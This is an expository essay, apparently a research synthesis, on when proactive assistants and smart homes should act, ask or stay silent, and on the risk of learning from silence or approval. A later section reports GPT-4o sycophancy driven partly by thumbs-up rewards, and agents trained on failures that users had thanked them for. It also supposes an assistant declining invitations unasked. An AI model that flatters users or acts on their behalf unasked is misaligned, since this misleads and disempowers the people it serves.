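The study used 80% as its example of high confidence, but in the worked example a system that is 80% confident should still ask. It should act only if a wrong action scores at least 0, meaning it is no worse than missed help. This is plausible for a light or a fan, and Chiang and colleagues report that participants often did not mind a mistaken action if it seemed reasonable or potentially useful.

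A 2024 experiment with a simulated voice assistant had a different result. The researchers rented a studio apartment and fitted it with a smart speaker, lights, blinds, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner. Six people each spent about two and a half hours there, cooking, exercising or watching films. They believed they were testing an early version of the assistant, but a design student in another building was watching through four cameras, guessing what they might need and typing what the speaker should say. Because a person was making these judgements, the assistant was probably better at reading a situation than any product then on sale.

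The students could have operated the devices silently but always asked first, and all six users approved. One was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said the offer was "exactly what I wanted", but he objected to the idea of the assistant doing it without his permission. Another started a film while a song was playing and was glad when the assistant offered to stop the song. She also wanted it to ask, even in such an obvious case.

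The guitarist and the film-watcher were both worried about mistakes. The guitarist said that what counts as loud depends on the person and the situation, and the film-watcher said she might occasionally want both sounds and would be annoyed at having to turn the music back on. By their reasoning, a sufficiently accurate system could act unasked, though they doubted that any system would be accurate enough. A stronger reading, which goes beyond their explanations, is that these users valued being asked for its own sake. If they preferred a question even to a correct unrequested action, the system should never act unasked, however accurate it becomes. Horvitz's framework can represent that preference, but it contradicts his expectation that doing the right thing is better than asking about it.

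The students started or extended a conversation 180 times across the six sessions, about once every five minutes, and nobody reported annoyance. People declined or ignored many of the offers but still liked getting them. One woman refused an offer to turn off an idle television because she might want it again soon, but she hoped the assistant would keep offering. If a declined offer is still useful, the 0.8 in the worked example may be too low.

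This result calls for caution. The experimenters had told the students to respect the user's agency, so the students' habit of always asking is not independent evidence about good design. The users were young, had volunteered to try a new assistant and had nothing urgent to do. People may enjoy being asked a question every five minutes for an afternoon but find it unbearable by the second week.

*Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021) reports a longer study, in which 13 people spent three weeks with Google Home speakers modified to start conversations. The conversations were essentially short surveys designed to find out when people were willing to talk. Using the data, a machine-learning model predicted with 71.6% accuracy whether someone would respond. How good that is depends on how often people responded. If they had answered seven prompts in ten, a model that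 always predicted a response would have been 70% accurate.

How available people felt was related to how bored they were and what mood they were in, which is the more useful finding for Horvitz's rule. People reported their own boredom and mood, and a smart speaker can't easily sense either. How much a question disturbs someone therefore depends partly on facts the system may have to interrupt them to learn. A response is also only a rough sign that the interruption was welcome, since people can answer a speaker politely and still wish it hadn't spoken.

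The assumption that a question always scores 0.8 also fails when people say yes without thinking. If a wrong action scores −9, as in the earlier case, and people approve one in ten of the actions they don't want, the value of asking someone who doesn't have the goal falls from 0.8 to about −0.2. The system should then stay silent until p reaches roughly 0.6, instead of asking from 0.2. Careless approval makes it dangerous to suggest actions people probably don't want, and the same problem affects approval prompts in current AI agents. Horvitz's calculation treats every question separately, so it can't account for the effect of earlier questions on how carefully someone reads later ones.

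### When there may be no time to ask

Suppose that in an emergency, such as the house filling with gas, missed help scores −9 instead of 0, while a wrong action (closing some windows needlessly) still scores −1. If the house can only act or do nothing, the threshold for acting falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

If the house can also ask, and a question still scores 0.8, it should ask at any probability from about 0.02 to 0.9 and act only above 0.9, the same threshold for acting as in the ordinary case. Danger justifies speaking up much sooner, but doesn't by itself justify acting without permission. The threshold for acting falls when a question might fail. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody responds in time to a real leak, it drops from 0.9 to about 0.45.

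In *The House That Saves Me?*, Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) tested how people feel about a house that protects them. They invited 48 people aged 18 to 32, mostly students, into a small experimental house on a German university campus. While the participants sorted 200 coloured cubes, the house warned them, in random order, of a gas leak in the area, intense heat, an unstable power supply and a plant with dry soil. Everyone knew the dangers were simulated.

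For a third of the participants, the house only advised them, for example, to close the windows and turn off the fan. For another third, it announced what it was going to do and gave them 30 seconds to stop it with a button. For the rest, it acted at once and let them cancel or undo the action.

Participants said they would want more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life, but 37 of the 48 did not want a fully autonomous house even then. They felt that the advice-only house interrupted them more than the one with the timer, especially in the more dangerous situations, because they had to stop sorting and act on the advice themselves. When the danger was minor, the house that acted at once interrupted them less than the one with the timer.

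More automation did not always make people feel less in control. They reported more control with the house that acted immediately than with the timer during the gas leak, but less during the heat warning. Henkel and colleagues think this depended on whether people agreed with the action. Almost everyone approved of shutting the windows against gas, but many disliked opening the door and all the windows in response to heat. Some thought this would let in more hot air, and one woman thought it would invite burglars.

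In the disagreement over heat, the house correctly detected that it was hot, and the residents may well have wanted to be cooler, but the house chose the wrong remedy. Horvitz's calculation doesn't account for this kind of mistake because it uses a single probability that "the person has the goal". A designer would have to estimate the chance that someone wants this particular action, at this moment, with the door open.

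In a second study, 16 people aged 19 to 67, four of whom had taken part in the first, watched recordings of the house and discussed what could go wrong. One had lived in a dormitory where energy-saving shutters woke him every morning at six for no reason he could see. The researchers asked whether a house should wait for permission or act after a countdown unless someone objects. Five preferred permission, eight the countdown, and three could not decide. A supporter of the countdown pointed out that in a fire he might be "already unconscious on the floor". A father wondered what would happen if his seven-year-old son gave the permission.

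The countdown is a fourth option beyond Horvitz's three. It resembles a question, except that the house acts if nobody answers. This suits a gas leak, when people may be asleep, but it is a poor way to authorise something the household would refuse if they noticed the countdown.

The same 16 people said how long a countdown should last in different cases, and their median answers follow the rule's logic quite closely.

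| Suspected problem | Action | Preferred countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Close the windows | 7.5 seconds |
| Poor air quality | Turn on the air conditioning | 1 minute |
| Fire | Turn on the sprinklers | 2 minutes |
| Poor air quality | Buy a new air filter | 24 hours |

Closing the windows is urgent and easy to reverse, while a new filter costs money and can wait. Sprinklers were the hard case because fire and water damage are both expensive. Some people wanted the sprinklers on immediately, and others wanted the system to wait up to 15 minutes. With only 16 participants, the exact times mean little, but the disagreement is informative because it came from people weighing the same two risks differently.

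### Help that nobody requested

A question takes a person's attention and time. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) propose another drawback, that an unrequested offer can suggest the person needs help. They call the resulting feeling self-threat and measured it with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In some versions they asked for help, and in others the same help arrived unrequested. When ChatGPT helped without being asked, average self-threat was 2.70, compared with 2.37 when it was asked. Willingness to accept the help was lower, at 4.91 compared with 5.43, and people also thought they would be less likely to use the technology in future.

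Whether the help was requested had only a small effect on people who read about ChatGPT, explaining less than 1% of the variation in self-threat. The effect was much larger for Taylor, the human colleague, whose unrequested help raised self-threat from 1.83 to 2.83. Unrequested help from ChatGPT was about as threatening as unrequested help from Taylor. ChatGPT was more threatening only when people had asked for help. Harari and Amir attribute this difference to a missing sense of give and take with AI, whereas a colleague who does someone a favour can expect one back.

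The second experiment compared asking with acting. Another 571 workers read about PPointAI, an invented add-on for PowerPoint. It either responded to a request, offered to help and waited for an answer, or announced that it "took the liberty" of producing a draft. Average self-threat was 2.47 after a request, 2.93 after an offer and 2.84 after the finished draft. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Harari and Amir had expected an offer to be less threatening than a finished draft because it leaves the decision with the user, but they found no evidence that it was.

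If this holds in real use, designers who treat asking as an easy, safe compromise between acting and waiting are underestimating its drawbacks. However, the offer required people to upload their data first, whereas the draft was already done. A politely worded offer that required no work might have done better.

Harari and Amir's result also comes from a situation in which acting was almost harmless, because an unwanted draft can be deleted. Offering to transfer money may be just as hurtful as transferring it without asking, but the money stays in the account. The finding is a reason to make fewer offers, but a much weaker reason to act without asking when the action is hard to undo.

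The experiments give good evidence that unrequested help makes an imagined assistant less appealing, and weaker evidence that self-threat is the reason. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, but the experiments did not vary threat separately. Someone who found the assistant pushy might have reported both more threat and less willingness to accept help.

Other research has found proactive help more welcome. In *May I Interrupt?*, an online survey, people rated eight scenarios in which a smart speaker started a conversation. The researchers called the ratings surprisingly positive, though respondents worried about privacy. The users in the simulated apartment liked most of what the assistant offered, including reminders to wash the dishes. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for ComPeer, a peer-support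 chatbot that sends the first message. Its users reported better stress management and greater satisfaction than people using a version that waited for them to write first.

Luo and colleagues' own experiment is the closest match to Harari and Amir's because it also compared requested with unrequested help, but this time participants actually received the help. They solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a red one. Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which shrank by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the AI made, and participants kept the average of what was left. One group of 22 pressed a button to get help. A second group of 22 decided before each puzzle how long they could sit idle before the AI intervened and how many moves it would then make. A third group had no AI.

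The two groups with AI performed about equally well and received similar amounts of help, but the people with the idle timer thought better of the AI. This looks like the opposite of Harari and Amir's result. The difference could be that sliding toy cars reflects less on professional competence than giving a client presentation does, or that participants knew when help would come and could stop it with a click.

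Most importantly, they had set the timer themselves. They did not ask for help at the moment it arrived, but they had asked for it in advance, and people are unlikely to take a rule they set themselves as a comment on their ability. To test whether this mattered, researchers would need to compare timers that people set with identical timers that the system chose for them.

The people who liked the timer best made more efficient moves than the group without AI and got about as far with the puzzles, but they finished with less money after paying for the help.

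## What a system learns from corrections and from silence

Horvitz's rule needs a number for how bad each mistake is, and in LookOut the designers or the user had to supply it. Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, wanted a house to learn such values from how its occupant used the switches. He tried this in his own home, a former school near Boulder that he called the Adaptive House. A 1992 renovation added nearly five miles of cable for sensors that recorded light, sound, temperature, movement and whether each door and window was open. It also let a computer control 22 banks of lights, each with 16 levels of brightness, along with fans, heaters and the furnace.

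Mozer argued in *The Neural Network House* (1998) that home automation had never become popular partly because somebody has to program it, which people won't do if they won't program a video recorder. His software, ACHE ("adaptive control of home environments"), was meant to make programming unnecessary by monitoring what the occupant did.

### Putting a price on discomfort

ACHE had to keep the occupant comfortable and also save energy. Either aim is easy to achieve alone, since the house could stay at 70°F all year or switch everything off. Mozer combined them by expressing both in money and having the software minimise the average total:

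J = E [ lim(κ→∞) (1/κ) × Σ ( d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ) ]

Here t numbers the time intervals, and the sum runs over the next κ of them. d(xₜ) is the cost of discomfort when the house is in state x, and e(uₜ) is the cost of the energy that decision u uses. Dividing by κ gives the average per interval, and the limit extends that average into the indefinite future. E stands for expected value, which is needed because nobody knows in advance when the occupant will come home. ACHE looked for the way to run the house that had the lowest expected cost of discomfort plus energy over the long run.

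To weigh discomfort against the price of electricity, Mozer needed what he called a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor". *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, a set of slides by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, gives the values for lighting. Electricity cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each light that the occupant adjusted by hand counted as one cent. A 100-watt bulb uses 0.72 cents of electricity an hour, so correcting one light counted as much as leaving the bulb on for about 1.4 hours.

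The lighting system was also slow to respond, so every quarter of a second a neural network predicted which parts of the house someone would enter within the next two seconds. Failing to turn on a needed light before the person arrived cost a tenth of a cent, and so did turning on a light where nobody entered.

In *The Neurothermostat* (1997), Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier calculated the cost of a cold house from the work its occupant would lose. They assumed that a day spent 5°C below the chosen temperature would cost someone between one and three hours of productive work. They valued that work at a salary of $28 an hour, so the same cold would count half as much for someone earning half that salary. The first degree of error cost nothing, and beyond that the cost grew with the square of the gap. At the lower estimate of lost work, ten minutes at 4°C below the chosen temperature cost 7 cents,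 while running the furnace for those ten minutes cost about 12 cents.

The salary formula at least puts a price on being cold whether or not the person complains. Under the lighting prices, someone who disliked the light but left the switch alone added nothing to the discomfort cost. If the switches had been harder to reach, the house would probably have recorded fewer corrections, and its discomfort score would have improved.

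### How the house learned a light level

ACHE chose light levels with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each possible action costs in each situation. The estimate for action u in situation x is written Q(x, u). Each time the house tries the action, it updates the estimate:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) × Q(x, u) + α × [ c + λ × min Q(x′, u′) ]

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest experience, which is the cost just incurred, c, plus the lowest estimated cost of any action the house could take in the next situation, x′. The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest experience counts, and λ sets how much the estimated future cost counts within it.

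Mozer and colleagues reasoned that lighting decisions have no long-term consequences, because the next decision completely undoes the last one. The future then looks the same whichever level the house picks, so we can leave it out of the comparison:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) × Q(x, u) + α × c

In Mozer's account, the lights stayed off the first time the occupant walked into a room, because the software initially assumed that he had no preference. If he turned them on, the software raised its estimate of the cost of leaving them off, and on his next visit it turned them on at their lowest level. If he made them brighter, it chose a higher level the next time. It found a level he left alone within three or four visits.

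That procedure finds a level that is bright enough, but it can't show whether a dimmer one would also do. In 5% of its decisions, the house therefore tried the next cheaper setting instead of the one with the lowest estimated cost. If the occupant did not complain, that counted in favour of the cheaper setting. Nest Labs later made a similar assumption when it read a lack of adjustments as satisfaction, but Mozer's house went further by changing the setting to test whether the occupant would complain.

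A constructed example shows how quickly silence can lower a system's cost estimate for dimmer lighting. Suppose a bank of lights at the occupant's preferred level draws 125 watts, and a typical stay in the room lasts half an hour. The electricity costs 0.45 cents. At the next level down it costs 0.3 cents, but the system's estimate starts with a one-cent penalty for discomfort, for a total of 1.3 cents. With a learning rate of 0.3, one probe that nobody corrects lowers the estimate to 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.0 cents, and further silence lowers it again.

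| Unanswered probes | Estimated cost of the dimmer level (cents) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.42 |

After the resident leaves the dimmer level uncorrected for the sixth time, it scores better than the preferred level, and the house adopts it as its usual choice. One decision in 20 is a probe, so six probes take about 120 decisions on average. The slides plot roughly 8,000 lighting events over about three months of evenings and nights, or about 90 a night across eight zones. A zone with an average share would reach 120 in about 11 nights, although a situation that rarely came up would take much longer.

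The occupant can reverse the change with a single correction. If he turns the lights up the first time the dimmer level appears as the usual choice, the estimate for that level jumps to about 0.68 cents and the house goes back to the brighter level. But the probes continue, and three more without a correction bring the estimate back below 0.45 cents. If the dimmer level had been in place for a long time before he objected, two such probes would be enough. Each correction therefore gives him, on average, about 40 to 60 decisions at the light level he prefers before he has to correct the house again.

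Probing is reasonable because people often set lights brighter than they need, and a house that never tried other settings would waste electricity for years because of one evening's choice. The test also takes little effort from the occupant, who can end it by touching a switch. Yet Mozer describes the goal as finding the "lowest acceptable intensity", which is different from the intensity someone likes. Once the house has adopted a dimmer level, it tests the next level down and compares it with the one it has just adopted.

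### What silence can mean

An occupant who is content with the dimmer light will leave the switch alone, but so will people in several other states of mind.

He may not have noticed. With 16 levels, one step down is a small change, and he had no brighter room beside him to compare it with. Or he may have noticed and disliked it, but correcting the light was more trouble than it was worth because he was carrying laundry or was in the hallway for only ten seconds. Don Norman, a cognitive scientist and design writer who had taught Mozer, made this point about lights that adjust to a person's mood in a 2006 lecture, *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*: "Yeah, you can change it back, but it's a nuisance to have to change ..."

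A system that treats silence as approval cannot tell when a user has simply given up. The occupant in the example has to repeat his correction indefinitely because the software cannot record it as permanent. If he tires of this and stops after the fifth time, the system treats that as approval too.

People may also leave a setting alone because someone else chose it. A guest who finds the living room gloomy may not want to touch the host's lights, and one partner may put up with a level because the other likes it. Mozer lived alone, so this problem rarely arose in his house. It would arise often in a family home, where a system would learn mainly from whoever is quickest to change the lights.

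How strongly silence suggests that people are content with a setting depends on how often they correct settings they dislike. Suppose the occupant is equally likely to dislike the dimmer level or be content with it, and never touches the switch when content. If he corrects a disliked level nine times in ten, six silences in a row leave about a one-in-a-million chance that he dislikes it. If he corrects it only one time in five, the chance is about 21%. (Someone who dislikes the light would stay silent six times with probability 0.8 to the power of six, or 0.26, and 0.26 ÷ 1.26 is 0.21.) ACHE makes the same calculation in both cases.

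The evidence is probably even weaker, because the silences are not independent. Someone who fails to notice a small change on Monday will probably fail to notice it on Thursday. A designer could interpret silence better by measuring how often an occupant corrects settings that bother him, but would need to find out what bothers him some other way, such as by asking.

Ignoring silence would not solve the problem either, because people rarely say that they approve of the lighting. If the house learned only from explicit approval, the dimmer level in the example would keep its one-cent penalty indefinitely, and someone who would have been happy with it would continue paying for the brighter one.

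### When the house trained its owner

Mozer also adapted to the house. As Norman tells it, Mozer would be at work at seven in the evening, realise that the house had started heating for his return, and decide that he had better go home. Mozer himself reported that he had made his schedule more regular to suit the house. After living with automatic lighting, he also found it annoying to control lights by hand. He regarded this mutual training as a virtue, and "Mutual adaptation" is the last lesson listed in the slides by Mozer and colleagues.

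Mozer has a point. People who share a house adjust to one another, and a regular schedule saved energy, which was one of his goals. He also knew exactly what was happening because he had built the system, and on reflection he approved of how it had changed him.

Norman objected that hardly anyone else would be in Mozer's position. Mozer had installed the system himself, loved neural networks, and could use every irritation in a publication. "So it's fine, but not for the rest of us," Norman concluded. A tenant or spouse would feel the same pressure to come home on time without having chosen the system, and might not know how to change it. Norman also complained more broadly that people and machines issue commands to each other and never really discuss anything. Mozer could not tell his house that he would be late and didn't mind a cold kitchen. Today an app could handle that message, but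 it would not help someone who has come to feel that they ought to be home.

Mozer's case is a single anecdote about an enthusiast, so it can't show how common such effects are. It is still striking that he felt he should go home even though he had every reason to know that nobody was waiting for him.

To keep the calculations manageable, Mozer and colleagues assumed in the heating paper that indoor temperature does not affect whether someone is home. The controller could then predict the occupant's movements once and compare heating plans against that single forecast. This assumption is reasonable for an occupant who doesn't know what the furnace is doing, but Mozer did know, and he sometimes went home because of it.

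This creates a loop. Suppose, using invented figures, that he would normally be home by seven on six evenings out of ten. The software predicts that he will be there and heats the house. On two of the other four evenings, he comes home early because he thinks of the warm, empty house. The software now records him home by seven on eight evenings out of ten, and its next forecast gives a higher probability that he will be there. Its forecasts have become more accurate, partly because he has changed his behavior to fit them.

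The published tests could not have detected this. Mozer and colleagues compared their controller with ordinary heating policies in a simulation that replayed eight months of real comings and goings at the house. Under the lower estimate of lost work, the predictive controller cost $6.77 a day in fuel and discomfort combined, against $7.85 for a constant 22.5°C and $8.12 for a thermostat that followed the average departure and return times for each day of the week. This is good evidence that even an irregular schedule contains patterns a heating system can use. But the simulated resident came home at the recorded times whatever the furnace did, and always wanted the same temperature.

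The assumption that each lighting decision completely undoes the last has a similar weakness. It is true of the lamps but less true of a man who has got used to automatic lights and is now irritated by switches. His irritation might affect the training data, since someone who hates using switches may put up with a poor setting rather than correct it. ACHE treated preferences as something to discover, but later researchers have built models in which a person's preferences change in response to the system.

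### Assistants trained on approval

Developers of AI assistants also have to turn reactions into numbers. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developers choose the signals and their weights, much as Mozer set the cost of a correction at one cent.

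In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept this behaviour in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they were probably one cause among several.

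User approval also helped the update get through testing. A small number of people tried the model before launch, and the results suggested that they liked it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. A thumbs-up is a much clearer signal than an untouched light switch, but it reflects how an answer felt at the time. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting their job may give a thumbs-up immediately and find out months later whether the advice was good.

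*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations with an AI assistant. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality or lead them to judgements and actions that were not really their own. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average, and this held for every type of disempowerment studied. The comparison covers only conversations that people chose to rate, and the flagged ones may also have differed in subject. Even so, a company that trained on these ratings without correcting for this would reward some of the most concerning conversations.

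Acceptance is a weaker signal than a rating, because people often accept wrong answers, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Continued use is weaker still. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it examines when it tries out a new model on a small group of users. People may keep using an assistant because it helps them, but also out of habit, because switching takes effort, or because their employer chose it, and they may leave a dim light alone for similar reasons.

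Some newer training methods avoid counting silence as approval. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from the user's next message. In one example, a person asks for a short, friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 times 4. Under the rule used in Mozer's house, the lack of complaint would count in favour of the email. Under the new method, an unrelated message counts for almost nothing, either for or against the earlier response.

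Comments on the answer itself are more informative, but still difficult to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took users' follow-up messages from two large collections of chatbot conversations. They tested whether a model improves when its training includes what users objected to, not only that they objected. This helped on a test of short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

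The closest modern counterpart to Mozer's house is a set of experiments with small AI agents that learn every night from reactions to the day's work. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated "lives", the longest lasting a year. Each day the agent attempted 30 tasks, mostly shopping for a product that matched a request, and a simulated user reacted in words or said nothing. At night the agent trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes, and the experiments varied the judge.

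Some agents judged their own work, and they improved at first and then got worse. Others relied on a separate model that saw only the user's request and reaction, not the result. That model learned nothing from silence, but early versions had trouble interpreting polite reactions. The first version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. On the first night with the second version as judge, three of five agents collapsed after training on failures that users had been polite about.

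A third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five agents using it performed almost as well as agents trained on the true results. They then declined slowly, and by day 60 they were no better than agents that judged themselves, although their lessons were still accurate. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few lessons, because the judge discarded ambiguous reactions. A smart home that learned only from explicit praise would have the same problem. False lessons did more sudden damage. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping task, the share of failures among an agent's lessons strongly predicted how badly it ended up performing (a rank correlation of −0.81).

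These agents were very small by current standards and their users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how often real people thank an assistant for a failure. They are better evidence of how a small misreading grows when each night's training builds on the previous night's.

In a customer-service test, the agent learned the wrong things even though the judge read the simulated customers' reactions correctly. The customers could see the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to make the change. They thanked it when it seemed to have helped, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. People using an anticipatory assistant will often have even less information. For example, someone who doesn't know that the assistant turned down an invitation on their behalf can't correct that decision.

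## How older people live with monitoring and assistance at home

In ambient assisted living, a mistake often reaches other people before the person at home can correct it, whereas someone who dislikes what a learning thermostat has done can turn the dial. For example, if the sensors miss a woman leaving her flat, the call centre may get no answer from her and phone her son during a meeting. She finds out when she comes home.

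### From sensor readings to a phone call

The sensors record very little. A motion detector registers movement in the bathroom at 7:12, a contact sensor registers the front door opening at 9:40, and a pad in the bed registers someone getting up. Software infers the person's routine by counting these events over days or weeks.

Aman, Kumari and colleagues (2026), in *Routine-Deviation Detection in Smart-Home Sensor Networks Using GRU Prediction*, did this with 28 days of motion and door readings from the homes of four older people who lived independently. The software added up the events in each hour for four areas: the kitchen and living room, the bedroom, the washroom and the front door. A small neural network, trained separately for each person, then used the previous three days to predict the next day's activity. It predicted only the area where that person was most regular, which was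 the bedroom for two people and the front door for the other two. The deviation score for a day was the gap between the actual count, A, and the predicted count, Â:

D = |A − Â|

If the network predicted 120 bedroom events and the sensors recorded 45, the score would be 75. The software flagged any day whose score reached the 95th percentile of scores from the first three weeks.

A flag means only that the day was unusual. In one home the software flagged two of the seven test days, and the researchers could not tell from the sensor data what had happened. They wanted a person to look at a chart of each flagged day, since visitors, a holiday or a faulty sensor could all explain the flag. The threshold for flagging a day also depends largely on the one or two oddest days, because three weeks of data give at most 18 scores (the first three days have no prediction). And when an hour contained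 no events, the software filled it with the activity from the hour before. This gives the network continuous data, but it is a strange choice for a safety system, because an hour without movement may be the most important one to notice.

Software that analyses a whole day's activity at a time is too slow to help someone who has fallen, so commercial systems also use simpler rules. QuietCare, an American system, had a temperature sensor and sensors on the refrigerator and the bathroom, bedroom and front doors. It raised an alert if, for example, nobody passed the bedroom door in the morning or someone stayed in the bathroom too long. A call centre phoned the resident first and then the family, and sometimes sent an ambulance crew if nobody answered. The Canadian service in *Stakeholder Perspectives on In-home Passive Remote Monitoring to Support Aging in Place* texts or phones a relative.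 Relatives can also log in to see sensor activity and 15-second video clips of the home's entrance.

Slow changes call for a different response from emergencies. In *An Integrated Home-Based Self-Management System to support the Wellbeing of Older Adults*, Doyle, Kealy and colleagues distinguish "red flags", such as a fall, from "orange" flags, such as someone going out less often than they used to. In their development of 16 smart flats in Dundalk, Ireland, residents received the information themselves, through devices such as an iPad, instead of it going to a carer or doctor. A resident who saw that she was going out less could decide whether that was a problem.

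### Why most alerts are false alarms

Real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose something is seriously wrong on one day in 200, or about two days a year, and the system flags 80% of those days. Suppose it also flags 5% of ordinary days, as a 95th-percentile threshold would if the person's routine stayed the same. Over 1,000 days, it would flag four of the five bad days and about 50 of the 995 ordinary ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be real.

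A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies. The second column below assumes that it flags 1% of ordinary days and 60% of bad ones.

| In 1,000 days | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 50 | 10 |
| Emergencies caught, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 7% | 23% |

With the lower threshold, one resident would have about 18 false alarms a year, and a housing provider with 23 such residents would have more than one a day. A system that caught four in five emergencies could flag no more than one ordinary day in 250 for half of its alerts to be real.

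### Refusing, agreeing and quitting

Clara Berridge, who researches ageing and technology at the University of Washington, studied QuietCare in six subsidised apartment buildings for older people in an American city. The residents had low incomes and lived independently, and the non-profit that ran the buildings had offered them the system for six years at $5 to $15 a month. *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019) reports interviews with 20 residents, five of whom had quit the system, 11 emergency contacts (mostly relatives) and ten staff. Her companion paper on privacy, *Breathing Room in Monitored Space*, counts 49 interviews in six buildings. That total matches these 41 people, because eight of the staff gave two interviews, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

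Only 23 residents were using QuietCare at the time, and another eight had stopped using it in the previous year. Most people in the buildings had never had it. According to the social workers, none of the more than 200 Russian-born residents had agreed to it. One social worker said they would ask, "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?" Most of them already had an emergency button paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and they thought that someone who needed help should get a human helper.

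Some of those who accepted the system did not want it either, so the number of sign-ups overstates residents' enthusiasm. A Chinese-speaking social worker said that her clients took it because she had promoted it and they did not want to give her a hard time. "I know they don't like it," she said. Residents relied on the social workers for access to services and, in many cases, for kind treatment in a city where they met a lot of hostility, so refusing was awkward. The staff also avoided the words "monitor" and "watching", and eventually settled on comparing the sensors to the ones that open automatic doors.

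Several Chinese- and Korean-born residents rejected the purpose of the alerts. They did not want anyone to prolong their lives if they became severely ill, and said things like "When the time comes, I am ready." Residents born in the United States were more hopeful, according to the social workers, and tended to sign up because they had fallen before.

False alarms drove people away. According to the social workers, complaints about calls at night or at work came from the parents rather than the adult children who received the calls. The parents could not bear to be a burden, and some begged to be let out of the programme. Chinese and Korean American residents quit at the highest rate.

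One Korean-speaking woman gave up the sensors after a false alert brought an emergency crew, who broke down her door while she was out. The building's superintendent told her to pay for the door. She did not have enough English to argue, and was still visibly upset when she described it two years later. The language barrier made ordinary alerts frightening too. Call centre staff spoke English first and connected an interpreter only once someone had answered, apparently to save time and money. A social worker told her clients to learn one phrase for emergencies, "Chinese, Chinese, Chinese!", but a resident objected that in a crisis "you forget everything so you speak Chinese".

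Berridge and her colleagues base their account of cultural differences more on social workers than on residents, and the groups are far too small to show how Korean or Russian immigrants in general respond to sensors. The interviews are better evidence of the assumptions built into the system about how older people live. *Active subjects of passive monitoring* (Berridge, 2015) concludes that these assumptions caused many users unwanted disruption. The alert rules suggest some of them, since they suit a person who sleeps in the bedroom, gets up in the morning, answers the phone in English and has a relative who can be interrupted. A resident who dozed off on the sofa and slept late could set off an alert without being in any trouble.

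### Did residents change their routines?

Mozer started keeping more regular hours to suit his house, and monitored residents might have a stronger reason to do so, since an unusual day could prompt a phone call to their children. Berridge's 2015 paper mentions threats to residents' "behavioural autonomy" (their freedom to behave as they like at home), as well as creative "misuse" of the system, refusing it and quitting. But these threats don't show that residents changed their routines, and the 2019 paper describes residents who quit rather than rearranged their days.

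A client of Meals on Wheels, a food delivery service, described self-censorship more directly, though from outside these buildings. Berridge (2021) quotes the client in slides for a talk. The client thought monitoring could make a person afraid to do anything. Asked for an example, the client laughed and said, "suppose I'm not supposed to cheat" and go to the refrigerator for something. QuietCare did have a sensor on the refrigerator, but the client was imagining the situation, so the quotation is evidence only of a fear.

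The worry is still reasonable. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* cites other researchers' warning that people under observation may "normalize" their behaviour and so lose the freedom to be unusual. Sensor data would be a poor way to detect this. If a woman stopped going to the kitchen at night, her routine would look more regular and trigger fewer alerts, and a provider would probably conclude that the system was working well. Researchers would need to know how she lived before the sensors were installed and ask her what she had given up.

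### Whose worries set the alert rules

The residents in Berridge's 2015 paper cared about safety, autonomy, privacy, control and contact with other people. The staff and relatives who promoted the monitoring had fewer concerns, chiefly safety and efficiency.

Interviews in the United Kingdom found a similar difference. For *Understanding the Value of a Proactive Telecare System*, Fothergill, Holland and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about a service that checks on older people every day. The 15 users valued feeling safe, in control and connected to others. Some of the four relatives and six members of staff valued the chance to spot declining health early. One relative had noticed that an older woman missed check-ins only when she was less well. The relatives interviewed were not from the users' families, so the study can't show whether members of the same family disagreed.

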